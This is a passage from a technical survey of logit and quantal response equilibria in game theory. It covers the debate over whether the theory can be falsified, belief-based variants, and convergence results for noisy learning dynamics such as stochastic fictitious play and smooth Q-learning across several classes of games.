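A game can also have several logit equilibria at the same β. Their number is odd except in borderline games, and the extra ones lie on curves that join two Nash equilibria or on stretches where the principal branch bends back on itself. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows that a game can have several logit equilibria even when its Nash equilibrium is unique, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0.1 from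 mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 11.1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. At β = 2, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates 10% of the time. There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one player cooperates 45% of the time and the other almost never does. Against a near-certain defector, cooperating earns only 0.1 less than defecting, which barely affects a player's choice at β = 2. Against a frequent cooperator, defecting earns much more than cooperating. The lopsided equilibria disappear at very low and very high β.

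### Noise is not mixing

At the Nash equilibrium of the matching pennies game, Column plays Left one time in ten only because that keeps Row indifferent. Left and Right give Column the same expected payoff, so a logit player in Column's place would play each half the time.

In 1973, John Harsanyi gave a better explanation of why players would play a mixed equilibrium. He added a small random shock to each of a player's payoffs, which only that player can see. Each player then strictly prefers one action, but appears to the others to be mixing because they can't see the shocks. As the shocks shrink to zero, the probability of each action approaches its probability in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this purification.

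Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) note in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a QRE is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private shocks, provided that the shocks are independent across players and everyone knows their distribution. Harsanyi used the same structure but let the shocks vanish in order to justify the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey kept the shocks at a fixed size and treated the resulting distance from the Nash equilibrium as a prediction.

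The logit equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium, because one player's noise can give the others a reason to move the same way. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, two firms each set a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, and the other has to match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each firm wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60, whatever the fraction is. If the fraction is 0.8, undercutting gains little, so a noisy firm often charges more than 60. That makes a high price more profitable for the other firm, which raises its price too. Using a β estimated from a different experiment, Goeree and colleagues calculate an average price in the logit equilibrium of 128 when the fraction is 0.8 and 78 when it is 0.2.

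### Can the theory fit anything?

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE, in its general form, can fit any frequencies of play in any single game, as long as every action occurs sometimes. Some set of shocks with an average of zero will make those frequencies a QRE. This remains true if the shocks to a player's actions must be independent of each other, or if they must all have the same distribution, but not if they must meet both requirements.

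The matching pennies game illustrates their construction. Suppose Row plays Up only 10% of the time although Column plays Left 90% of the time. Up then has an expected payoff of 8.1 and Down 0.1, so Row makes a large mistake 90% of the time. If the shock to Down is +9 with probability 0.9 and −81 with probability 0.1, and Up has no shock, then the average shock is zero and Down looks better 90% of the time, which matches Row's play.

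Alternatively, both actions could have shocks spread evenly between −45 and 45, with Down's shock always equal to Up's plus 9, wrapping around to the bottom of the range when it passes the top. Each shock on its own has the same distribution, but Down's is higher by 9 in 90% of cases. Ordinary logit choice can explain Column's behaviour, because Left gives Column a higher payoff and a logit player with β ≈ 2.7 would choose it 90% of the time.

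Haile and colleagues concluded that any test of QRE is really a test of what the researcher assumes about the shocks, but they did not present their result as a refutation of the theory. In their view, a good fit in one game means little if those assumptions rule out few outcomes. Most applications assume logit with a single β, which usually rules out many. Bland and Turocy point out that the logit equilibria of a game form one-dimensional curves. In the matching pennies game, the equilibria in the table lie on a curve through a square of possible outcomes.

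But even logit can allow a wide range of behavior. Haile and colleagues cite a game with three actions per player from McKelvey and Palfrey's own paper. Above a certain β, the logit equilibrium puts almost no probability on one of Row's actions. Depending on β, it can split the remaining probability between the other two in nearly any proportion, as long as a particular one of them is at least as likely as the other. Fitting β to data from that game therefore uses one free parameter to match one observed proportion.

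Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of this argument by restricting the noisy responses directly, without assuming a formula for them. A regular response function gives every action some probability and varies smoothly with payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its payoff rises and the others stay the same, and actions that pay more are more likely than actions that pay less. A regular QRE is a fixed point of such functions, and Brouwer's theorem again shows that one exists.

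These conditions allow only a fifth of the possible pairs of choice probabilities in the matching pennies game. If Column plays Left with probability above 0.1, Up pays more, so Row must play Up more than half the time. Right then pays more, so Column must play Left less than half the time. Every equilibrium therefore has Up between 0.5 and 1 and Left between 0.1 and 0.5. Row's 10% in the example above is far outside this region. Logit players can reach any point inside it if each has a separate precision. For example, Up is 0.7 and Left is 0.4 when Row has β ≈ 0.28 and Column has β ≈ 1.

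Goeree and colleagues also proved that in every regular QRE of such a game, a larger prize for Row at Up-Left makes Up more likely and Left less likely. The larger prize makes Row play Up more often for each probability of Left. Column's response to Row doesn't depend on that prize, and Column plays Left less as Row plays Up more. The equilibrium, where the two responses agree, therefore has more Up and less Left.

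Comparing two versions of the game gives a sharper test. If the prize is 0.5 instead of 9, the same reasoning leaves only outcomes where the probability of Up is at most 1/2 and the probability of Left is between 1/2 and 2/3. This region meets the region for a prize of 9 only at the point where both players choose uniformly. If the data from both versions fell in the same region, away from this point, they would contradict the theory, even if the researcher assumed a different amount of noise in each version.

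Independent, identically distributed shocks always give regular responses, as do interchangeable shocks, whose joint distribution stays the same when the actions' labels are swapped. Other plausible shocks don't always give regular responses. Goeree and colleagues consider three options with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent normal shocks, with a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others. The chooser takes the worst option about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. (The paper says the worst option is chosen about half the time, which would require a much larger variance.) Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

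The two sides agree about the mathematics, and the reply gives up the generality that Haile and colleagues objected to. Haile and colleagues accept that researchers can check in any game whether players choose actions with higher payoffs more often. But they prefer tests that compare games, assuming the shocks have the same distribution in each. Such a test ranks a player's actions by how much their payoffs rose from one game to the other. For any number of actions taken from the top of the ranking, their combined probability must not fall. Many studies give up this kind of check by estimating a new β for each version of a game. Haile and colleagues admit, however, that noise may change with the stakes, in which case the test would reject players who do respond noisily to payoffs.

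### Beliefs that are only roughly right

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, object instead to the theory's equilibrium assumption. They quote a behavioural economist's quip, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." Although players in a QRE make mistakes when they choose, the theory assumes they know exactly how often everyone else makes mistakes.

Goeree and Louis give an example in which each player has an action that is better whatever the other does. Row's payoff from Down is 3 higher than from Up if Column plays Left, and 1 higher if Column plays Right. Column's payoff from Right is 1 higher than from Left if Row plays Up, and 3 higher if Row plays Down. Whatever the players believe about each other, their best choices are Down and Right, which is the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium at β = 1, Row plays Up 24% of the time and Column plays Left 7% of the time. A small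 error in either player's beliefs would change these percentages, so the equilibrium holds only if the beliefs are exactly right. Goeree and Louis argue that nobody could work out such beliefs, because the equations have no exact solution in ordinary formulas.

Players might reach a logit equilibrium by gradual adjustment, without solving for it. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, model players who choose a number, such as a price, and keep adjusting it. Each player's number x drifts in the direction that raises expected payoff u(x), at a speed equal to the slope u′(x), while normally distributed noise pushes it up or down. The drift gathers choices where payoffs are high, and the noise spreads them out. The two effects balance when the density f of choices satisfies f′(x) = β u′(x) f(x), where β is 2 divided by the variance of the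 noise. The solution is a density proportional to exp(βu(x)), which is logit choice over a continuous range.

That explains how players could come to act as if their beliefs were correct, but it doesn't explain the noise. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) reports a common view that β measures experience. On that view, players in a QRE haven't finished learning, and as long as play stays steady, β should rise and behaviour should approach a Nash equilibrium.

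Goeree and Louis weaken the assumption about beliefs instead. In an M equilibrium, players need only choose better-paid actions more often, and their beliefs need only rank the actions in the right order. The result is a set of choices and a set of beliefs, with no β to estimate. In the matching pennies game, the set of choices is the region that regular QRE allows, but the set of beliefs is larger. Row may believe that Column plays Left with any probability above 0.1, since each such belief makes Up the better action. A Row player who expects Column to play Left 95% of the time is badly wrong but has no reason to change the ranking.

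Every finite game has an M equilibrium, and together a game's M equilibria contain all its regular QREs. The set of choices in any one M equilibrium covers at most 1/K! of the possibilities for each player with K actions. With two players, that is at most a quarter of the possibilities if each has two actions and 1/36 if each has three. Observed choices can therefore contradict the theory, although a game may have several of these sets. Goeree and Louis tested the theory with five versions of matching pennies for which logit equilibrium predicts identical play. Participants played the versions differently, and their beliefs didn't match what others did.

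*S Equilibrium* (2023) argues that the sets of choices are unrealistically large even in simple games, and that the condition on beliefs is too strict in requiring players to rank even the inferior actions correctly. It requires only that the most common choice be the best one given the player's beliefs.

### Payoffs judged from a few observations

In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) models players whose mistaken beliefs come from sampling. Each player in a large population observes k randomly chosen others, treats the proportions in that sample as the population state, and makes a logit choice based on the implied payoffs. A sampling logit equilibrium is a population state that reproduces itself when everyone chooses this way. It approaches the logit equilibrium as k grows. If β goes to infinity with k fixed, it approaches an older concept in which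 players take the best response to a small sample.

Sampling errors don't cancel out in choice probabilities. Suppose an action pays 1 less than the only alternative and β = 4, so a fully informed player chooses it 1.8% of the time. If players' samples make the gap look like 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, they choose the action 12% of the time in the first case and 0.2% in the second, or 6% on average. Osawa calls this increase a variance premium. It goes to actions whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of the alternatives, and with two actions it always goes to the less popular one.

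A second distortion, the curvature premium, arises when payoffs aren't proportional to population shares. If an action pays the square of the share playing it, and half the population plays it, the true payoff is 0.25. The average payoff estimated from samples of five is 0.30, because overestimating the share raises the square by more than an underestimate of the same size lowers it.

For large samples, the equilibrium is close to the ordinary logit equilibrium of a game with these premiums added to the payoffs. The premiums' effect on choice probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but the part due to variance grows with the square of β. Precise players therefore need much larger samples to behave as if fully informed.

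The analysis is simpler when each player observes only one other person. The next population state is then an average of the logit responses to each action, weighted by the share of people playing it. The population state therefore changes in the same way as the probabilities of a Markov chain (a process in which each step depends only on the current state). Because logit responses give every action positive probability, the chain has a single long-run distribution, so any game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium. Osawa proves that play approaches it from any starting point.

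Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. With full information and β = 4, this game has three logit equilibria, in which 2.4%, 23.5% and 99.97% of the population play A. If each player observes only one other, the only equilibrium has 98% playing A. A player who sees A almost always copies it, but one who sees B plays A 1.8% of the time. Players therefore leave B at a higher rate than they leave A, so nearly everyone ends up playing A.

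## In which games does noisy learning settle down?

Players who don't start at a logit equilibrium may never reach one. In the previous section's matching pennies game, players with β = 10 who keep responding to each other's last strategy never settle. Whether play settles depends on the game, the amount of noise and the way players adjust. Theorists have proved that play settles at every noise level under some kinds of adjustment in several broad classes of games, and under all the kinds covered here in any game if the noise is high enough.

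### Three ways to adjust

Here uᵢ(x) is the payoff of action i in the population state x, and L(x) is the logit response to that state, so Lᵢ(x) is proportional to exp(βuᵢ(x)). In a game with several players, x contains every player's mixed strategy and L(x) contains every player's response.

In iterated logit response, everyone switches at once:

x(k + 1) = L(x(k)).

In the logit dynamic, only a few members of the population reconsider at any moment, and those who do choose by the logit rule. The state moves towards the logit response, and slows down as it gets closer:

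dx/dt = L(x) − x.

In smooth Q-learning, each action's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [(uᵢ − ū) − (1/β)(ln xᵢ − ℓ)].

Here ū is the player's average payoff and ℓ is the average of ln xⱼ over the actions, both weighted by the current probabilities. The first part of the bracket raises the probability of actions with above-average payoffs. The second part raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones.

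All three processes come to rest at the logit equilibria. For the first two, this is because nothing changes when x = L(x). Smooth Q-learning is at rest when the bracket is zero for every action in use, so uᵢ − (1/β) ln xᵢ is the same for all of them. Then ln xᵢ equals βuᵢ plus a constant, which is the logit formula. Smooth Q-learning can also rest where some actions have probability zero, but play that starts with every action in use never approaches such a state, because the bracket grows without limit as xᵢ goes to zero.

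The processes can still behave differently away from equilibrium. In the first section's two-location game, location 1 pays 1.2 minus the share p of people who go there, and location 2 pays 0.5. At β = 5 the logit equilibrium is p = 0.61. Under the logit dynamic and smooth Q-learning, p rises whenever it is below 0.61 and falls whenever it is above, so play settles there. Under iterated logit response, a share that is 0.01 too high makes the next share about 0.012 too low, and the errors grow until p alternates between 0.89 and 0.28. People move toward the location that was less crowded last time, and because they all move at once, they overshoot.

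### From rounds of play to a smooth path

Real players act in separate rounds and draw their actions at random. In stochastic fictitious play, each player makes a logit response to the average of the opponents' past play. Let Z(t) list the share of the first t rounds in which each player took each action, and let a(t + 1) have a 1 for each action taken in the next round and a 0 for every other action. Then

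Z(t + 1) − Z(t) = [a(t + 1) − Z(t)] / (t + 1).

Given Z(t), the players draw their actions with probabilities L(Z(t)), so a(t + 1) equals L(Z(t)) plus a random error that averages zero. Substituting this gives

Z(t + 1) − Z(t) = [L(Z(t)) − Z(t)] / (t + 1) + error / (t + 1).

The first term is a small step along the logit dynamic, covering 1/(t + 1) units of time in each round and about ln t units after t rounds. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the steps can carry average play any distance, however late it is. The sum of 1/t² is finite, so the errors matter less and less. The combined effect of all errors after round 10,000 on any action's share has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. Average play therefore follows the solutions of the logit dynamic more and more closely. Mathematicians call this method stochastic approximation.

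Even when every solution of the differential equation converges, the random process may not. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a process that moves clockwise round a circle everywhere except at a single point, where it stops. Every solution of the differential equation ends at that point, but a random process that reaches it will sooner or later jump past it and start another lap, so it never converges even though the errors keep shrinking. To rule this out, one has to show that small, occasional pushes can't carry play round in a loop. It usually helps to find a strict Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that increases along every path until the path reaches a rest point.

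If average play does converge, the players' choice probabilities converge too, because the logit response is continuous.

The same differential equation also describes a large population. *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) models N people per unit of population, who each reconsider at random moments and pick the action that looks best after random shocks to the payoffs. One person's switch always changes the state by 1/N, so the randomness shrinks as N grows but not as time passes. A large population gets close to an equilibrium and stays there for a long but finite time. Given unlimited time, it visits every possible state, though in the games covered below it spends nearly all its time near stable equilibria.

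### Potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes action, a function f, the same for every player, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. For a population, the slope of f with respect to xᵢ is uᵢ(x). Games in which all players get the same payoff are potential games, and so are congestion games, in which, for example, drivers choose between roads that slow down as they fill.

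Add the entropy term from the derivation of the logit formula to the potential:

Π(x) = f(x) − (1/β)(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ).

Under the logit dynamic, Π changes at the rate

dΠ/dt = sum over i of [uᵢ − (1/β) ln xᵢ] × (Lᵢ − xᵢ).

Constants that are the same for every action have dropped out, because the changes Lᵢ − xᵢ add up to zero. For the same reason, we can replace uᵢ by (1/β) ln Lᵢ, which differs from it only by such a constant. This gives

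dΠ/dt = (1/β) × sum over i of (ln Lᵢ − ln xᵢ)(Lᵢ − xᵢ).

In each product the two factors have the same sign, so Π rises until L(x) = x. The proof for smooth Q-learning is just as short. Write gᵢ = uᵢ − (1/β) ln xᵢ for the adjusted payoff of action i. The equation for smooth Q-learning says that xᵢ grows at the rate gᵢ minus the average of g, so

dΠ/dt = sum over i of xᵢ gᵢ (gᵢ − average of g),

which is the variance of the adjusted payoffs. It is positive unless they are all equal, and then play is at a logit equilibrium.

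Play can't cycle because Π can't rise forever. Π contains an entropy term for each player, and players may differ in their β. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the result for other payoff shocks by replacing entropy with the matching cost function. Leonardos and Piliouras prove it for smooth Q-learning in games where a player's gain from switching actions equals the change in the potential times a positive factor, which may differ between players.

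A potential game can have several logit equilibria. If none of them is a borderline case, stochastic fictitious play ends at one where Π has a local maximum, though the argument doesn't determine which. The proof doesn't apply to iterated logit response, because a large jump towards L(x) can overshoot the maximum. This happens at β = 5 in the two-location game, even though that game has a potential.

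### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game there is nothing for the players to climb together, so the proof measures how much each could still gain. Suppose Row plays x and Column plays y, and let R and C be their logit responses to each other. Define Row's gap as the highest payoff plus entropy/β that Row could get against y, minus what x gets now, and define Column's gap in the same way. Their sum G is never negative, and it is zero only at a logit equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the players' actual payoffs cancel from G, leaving

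G = (best value for Row against y) + (best value for Column against x) − (entropy of x + entropy of y)/β.

Under the logit dynamic, y moves towards C and x towards R. Row's best value therefore changes at the rate of what R earns against C minus what R earns against y. Column's best value changes at the rate of what x earns Row against C minus what R earns Row against C. When we add the two rates, the payoff of R against C cancels. The entropy of x rises at least as fast as the entropy of R minus the entropy of x, because entropy is concave, and the same is true for y and C. Putting these together gives

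dG/dt ≤ −G.

The gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) for any positive noise level. In fictitious play, n rounds correspond to time t = ln n, so the gap shrinks like 1/n. There is only one logit equilibrium, because G is strictly convex and can't reach its minimum of zero at two points.

Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that play still converges if we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or add amounts that depend only on that player's own action or only on the opponents' actions. Multiplying payoffs has the same effect as changing β, a bonus for one's own action works like a shift in the shocks, and a bonus that depends only on the opponents' actions doesn't affect anyone's choice. The matching pennies game with a prize of 9 is zero-sum after such changes, because if we multiply Column's payoffs by 5, the parts that depend on both players' actions cancel when we add the two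 players' payoffs. Stochastic fictitious play therefore settles at the logit equilibrium at β = 10, where iterated logit response doesn't settle.

Players need a high β to get close to the Nash equilibrium, but a higher β also raises the proven bounds on how many rounds learning takes. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) measured the distance to equilibrium by ε, the total that the two players could gain by deviating. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 10 actions each, a noise level (1/β) of ε/(2 ln 10) is low enough, so ε = 0.1 requires β ≈ 46. If players know the payoffs and see each other's mixed strategies, the number of rounds needed is of order 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many rounds.

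If players see only their own payoffs, the bound grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by more than 256. This bound is still a large improvement on an earlier guarantee for learners with no exploration beyond the logit rule, which grew exponentially in 1/ε. It is only an upper bound, so actual learners may be much faster.

### Games that push back, and games that pull together

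Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that stochastic fictitious play converges in four classes of games. Two of them are zero-sum games and potential games. A third is symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable state (ESS), a mixed strategy x* that uses every action and earns more against any other nearby mix x than x earns against itself. In the two-location game, x* chooses location 1 with probability 0.7. If the population chooses it with probability 0.6 instead, x* earns 0.01 more than the population's own mix, because location 1 is underused and gives a higher payoff. Every game in this class has one logit equilibrium at each noise level, and play converges to it. The proof again uses the gap between the best value and the current value.

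In 2005, Hofbauer and Sandholm extended this result to all stable games. In these games, when a small group switches actions, payoffs improve less for the actions it joins than for the actions it leaves. Traffic games are the standard example, since drivers who switch roads slow the one they join and speed up the one they leave. Hofbauer and Sandholm's model allows any number of actions, and payoffs need not be proportional to population shares. In games with two separate roles, such as buyer and seller, stochastic fictitious play settles near a fully mixed Nash equilibrium only if the game is essentially zero-sum.

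The fourth class is supermodular games, in which actions are ordered and a higher action becomes more attractive when others choose higher actions. An example is a joint project between two people, each of whom finds extra effort more worthwhile the harder the other works.

The proof here uses the ordering of actions instead of a Lyapunov function. When the opponents shift towards higher actions, the logit response does too, so a solution of the logit dynamic that starts above another stays above it. If everyone starts at the lowest action, repeated logit responses raise play towards the lowest logit equilibrium, and if everyone starts at the highest action, they lower it towards the highest equilibrium. All long-run behaviour lies between these two equilibria, so if the game has only one logit equilibrium, play converges to it.

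If there are several equilibria, almost all solutions of the logit dynamic converge to one of them. The exceptions can occur, for example, when five or more players sit in a ring and each wants to match the next player's action. With little enough noise, this game has two stable equilibria, and some solutions cycle forever on the boundary between the starting points that lead to one and those that lead to the other. Random errors should push play off such a boundary. Hofbauer and Sandholm could prove this in 2002 only for state spaces of one or two dimensions, but their later proof for large populations holds in any number of dimensions.

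### Smooth Q-learning and its adjusted payoffs

The smooth Q-learning equation describes a learner who keeps an estimate Qᵢ of each action's payoff and, after each round, moves it a fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff. The learner chooses by the logit rule, so Qᵢ equals (1/β) ln xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action. The probability of action i therefore grows at a rate of β times the difference between the change in Qᵢ and the average change. Substituting (1/β) ln xᵢ for Qᵢ gives the smooth Q-learning equation multiplied by αβ, which only sets the speed. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove derive the equation this way in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*. The derivation assumes that the learner updates every action's estimate at the same speed, as a learner with full feedback can.

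The result is closely related to fictitious play, in which each estimate is an average over all past rounds, so the latest round has a weight of 1/t. If time is measured as ln t, this corresponds to α = 1. In any two-player game under stochastic fictitious play, average play therefore follows the logit dynamic, while the probabilities of the players' next choices follow smooth Q-learning. Because both equations describe the same learning process, this helps explain why they settle in many of the same games.

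Leonardos and Piliouras observe that smooth Q-learning is the replicator dynamic of a modified game. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution, an action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The modified game uses the adjusted payoffs gᵢ, which give rarer actions a larger bonus. At β = 5, the bonus is 0.92 for an action the player takes 1% of the time and 0.14 for one taken half the time.

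In the modified game, total regret stays bounded however long the learner plays and whatever the opponents do. This is because ln xᵢ rises at the rate gᵢ minus the average of g. If the learner starts by choosing uniformly among n actions, ln xᵢ starts at −ln n and can never exceed 0. So the total by which any action's adjusted payoff beats the learner's average is at most ln n, or 2.3 for 10 actions. In the original game, the learner's regret can still grow by up to (ln n)/β per unit of time, the same limit as for fictitious play with a fixed β on average payoffs.

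### Players on a network

A polymatrix game is a network of players in which each link is a two-player game and each player uses the same strategy on all its links. The game is weighted zero-sum if the players' total payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, always add up to zero. Leonardos and colleagues proved that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique logit equilibrium in every such game if every player has a positive noise level.

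They measure the distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one player is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ) over the actions and is zero only when x = p. Differentiating it and using the fact that adjusted payoffs are equal at p gives, for each player,

d(divergence)/dt = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(p)) − (1/β) Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)(ln xᵢ − ln pᵢ).

When we take the weighted total over the players, the first sum cancels because the game is zero-sum. The second sum is positive unless x = p, so the total distance falls at every other point.

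Measured in the learner's own rounds, the distance to equilibrium shrinks at a rate of at least α, whatever β is. Players who replace 1% of their memory each round therefore get at least about 1% closer per round. If some players choose without noise, the proof fails, and in some networks play then cycles.

Outside zero-sum games, convergence may require high noise, and earlier results suggested that the noise needed grows with the number of players. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, showed that it depends instead on how the players are connected. Under one of their conditions, smooth Q-learning converges to a unique logit equilibrium if every player's noise level is higher than δ times the player's number of neighbours. Here δ is the most that one neighbour's change of action can alter the payoff of any of the player's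 actions. In a ring, every player has two neighbours, so for a given δ the noise needed to meet this condition does not grow with the number of players.

Another condition applies when every link is the same two-player game. It uses σ, a measure of how far the two players' interests coincide. To find it, add the two players' payoff matrices, after lining up their rows and columns, and take the norm of the result, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. In a zero-sum game σ is 0, so any positive noise is enough. Otherwise the noise level must be above σ/2 times the norm of the network's table of connections. That norm is 2 for a ring, √(N − 1) for a star with N players and N − 1 for a network in which everyone is linked. With σ = 1, play must settle if β is below these values:

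| Network | 11 players | 101 players |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Everyone linked | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The guarantee becomes almost useless as more players join a game in which everyone affects everyone, because players with β = 0.02 barely respond to payoffs.

Adding noise to stabilize play can leave players further from a Nash equilibrium. At a logit equilibrium, the most a player could gain by deviating is 1/β times the sum of its entropy and the logarithm of its largest choice probability. Hussain and colleagues therefore propose a central scheme that lowers the noise as far as possible while keeping play stable, to bring players closer to a Nash equilibrium.

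All these results treat each player, or each population, as having one strategy. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, studied populations whose members start with different strategies. Each member tracks its average regret for not having taken each action and applies the logit formula to these regrets. Regrets differ from average payoffs by the same amount for every action, so this is fictitious play in another form. Members of a population face the same payoffs, and the weight of their different starting points shrinks like 1/t, so their strategies become alike. Play then approaches smooth Q-learning. They proved that play converges to the unique logit equilibrium in weighted zero-sum network games, and to a connected set of logit equilibria in weighted potential network games.

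### Why enough noise always works

At a low β, people choose almost uniformly whatever the others do. Two very different states then lead to nearly the same response, so repeated responses bring play from all starting points together. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, worked out how much noise this takes when payoffs are linear, so that the payoffs at state x are Wx + b for a matrix W and a fixed list b.

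The first step is to find how strongly the logit formula reacts to payoffs. If the payoffs change by a small list v, the choice probabilities p change by β times

pᵢ × (vᵢ − average of v),

where the average is weighted by p. The matrix that turns v into these changes is the covariance matrix of a random draw from p. Its norm is therefore the largest variance that the entries of v can have when v has length 1. The variance of numbers in a range of width w is at most w²/4. For a list of length 1, w² = (vᵢ − vⱼ)² is at most 2, so the variance is at most 1/2. It reaches 1/2 when two actions each have probability 1/2 and their payoffs move in opposite directions.

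The second step is to remove the parts of W that can't affect choice. Changes in population shares always add up to zero, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. So W matters only through the projected matrix ΠWΠ, which we get by subtracting from each entry its row average and its column average and adding back the overall average. Combining the two steps gives, for any two states x and y,

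distance between L(x) and L(y) ≤ (β/2) × ‖ΠWΠ‖ × distance between x and y,

where ‖ΠWΠ‖ is the norm. If β‖ΠWΠ‖ is below 2, every response brings the two states closer by at least a fixed factor q = β‖ΠWΠ‖/2. There is then exactly one logit equilibrium. Iterated logit response approaches it by at least the factor q at each step, and the logit dynamic approaches it at a rate of at least 1 − q.

A common earlier argument bounded the change in choice probabilities by β times the change in payoffs, and so guaranteed convergence only up to 1 instead of 2. The improvement carries over to games with several players or populations. For two players who get the same payoffs, given by a matrix A, Hussain and colleagues' condition for identical links requires β‖A‖ to be below 1, while Wang's allows β‖ΠAΠ‖ up to 2.

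Wang's main example is a population with two actions, in which the payoff of each action is minus the share of people taking the other one. Everyone wants to do what most people do. Let m be the share taking the first action minus the share taking the second. The difference in payoffs is then also m, and the logit equilibria are the solutions of

m = tanh(βm/2).

The curve on the right passes through zero with a slope of β/2 and flattens out on either side. If β is 2 or less, the curve stays below the line m for every positive m, so an even split is the only equilibrium. If β is above 2, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once more on each side of zero. At β = 3 these crossings are at m ≈ ±0.86, where the population splits about 93 to 7 or 7 to 93. These two equilibria are stable and the even split is not. The norm of the projected matrix is 1 in this game, so the guarantee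 ends at β = 2, exactly where the even split stops being the only equilibrium.

Convergence can be very slow near the threshold. At β = 1.9, a small imbalance shrinks at a rate of 0.05 under the logit dynamic. In stochastic fictitious play, time in that dynamic corresponds to ln t, where t is the number of rounds played, so the imbalance shrinks like t^(−0.05). Halving it takes about a million times as many rounds as the players have already played. An observer would have trouble telling such a group from one with two stable equilibria.

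No proof that uses only β and the norm can improve on the threshold of 2, but play in many games settles well beyond it. In matching pennies with a prize of 9, the condition guarantees convergence only for β below 0.4, but iterated logit response also settles at β = 1. The two-location game has a norm of 1/2, so convergence is guaranteed for β below 4. Iterated logit response starts to alternate at about β = 4.17 in this game, while the logit dynamic converges at every β.

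### Populations at high and low noise

Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, proved that enough noise also makes play settle when payoffs aren't linear and there are several populations. In every population game, the logit dynamic converges exponentially fast to a single equilibrium when noise is above some level. If payoffs never change by more than M times the change in the state, any noise level above M is enough.

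At very low noise, play becomes stable again near strict Nash equilibria, in which each population takes a single action that has a strictly higher payoff than any other. Cianfanelli and Como showed that, once the noise is low enough, there is a stable logit equilibrium close to each strict Nash equilibrium, and that it approaches the Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

The reason is that people with a clear favourite hardly react to small changes in payoffs. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the slope of the logit response is 0.025 at β = 0.1, 0.21 at β = 2 and 0.0005 at β = 10. So people respond little when they are very noisy (low β), and also when they are very precise (high β) and the payoff gap is clear. The theorem doesn't cover starting points far from the strict equilibrium.

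As β rises, a game with several strict equilibria must therefore go from having one equilibrium that attracts all play to having several that each attract play starting nearby. In between, play may cycle. Cianfanelli and Como simulated a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie pays 2, a win 1 and a loss −1. Play settles at the even mix when β = 1, can cycle when β = 2, and settles near one of three strict equilibria when β = 5.

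They also found a new class of games in which play settles at every noise level, and it includes some traffic problems. For example, drivers might travel along several stretches in a row and choose among parallel roads on each one. Some populations of drivers mind delays more than others, and a lorry may add more to congestion than a car. Such a game is generally not a potential game, and it need not be a stable one.

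Cianfanelli and Como treat each stretch separately in their proof. A driver's total payoff is a sum over the stretches, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so logit choice among whole routes is equivalent to an independent logit choice on each stretch. Within a stretch, extra traffic on one road reduces the flow of drivers who choose it by exactly as much as it raises the flow onto the other roads. The total difference between any two traffic patterns therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), however precisely the drivers respond to delays.

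## When does noisy learning cycle or become chaotic?

The convergence theorems in the previous section need either a game with a special structure or a lot of noise. When neither condition holds, a logit equilibrium still exists, but play may move away from it. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when that happens.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of a for a win, −b for a loss and 0 for a tie. When each action has a share of 1/3, all three have the same payoff, so the uniform state is a logit equilibrium at every β. It is also the only one. If rock were the most common action in another equilibrium, paper would have a higher payoff than scissors and so be more common. Paper would then also have a higher payoff than rock and so be more common than rock, which is a contradiction.

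To find out whether play returns to the uniform state after a small disturbance, suppose that rock's share is 2ε too high, and that paper's and scissors' are each ε too low. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors then change by

(b − a)ε, (2a + b)ε and −(a + 2b)ε.

Rock's own payoff changes because a rock player meets fewer papers, which saves b each time, and fewer scissors, which costs a each time. Near the uniform state, the logit response moves each share by β/3 times the change in that action's payoff. We can split the response into two parts:

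(β/3) × [ (b − a)/2 × (2, −1, −1) + 3(a + b)/2 × (0, 1, −1) ] × ε.

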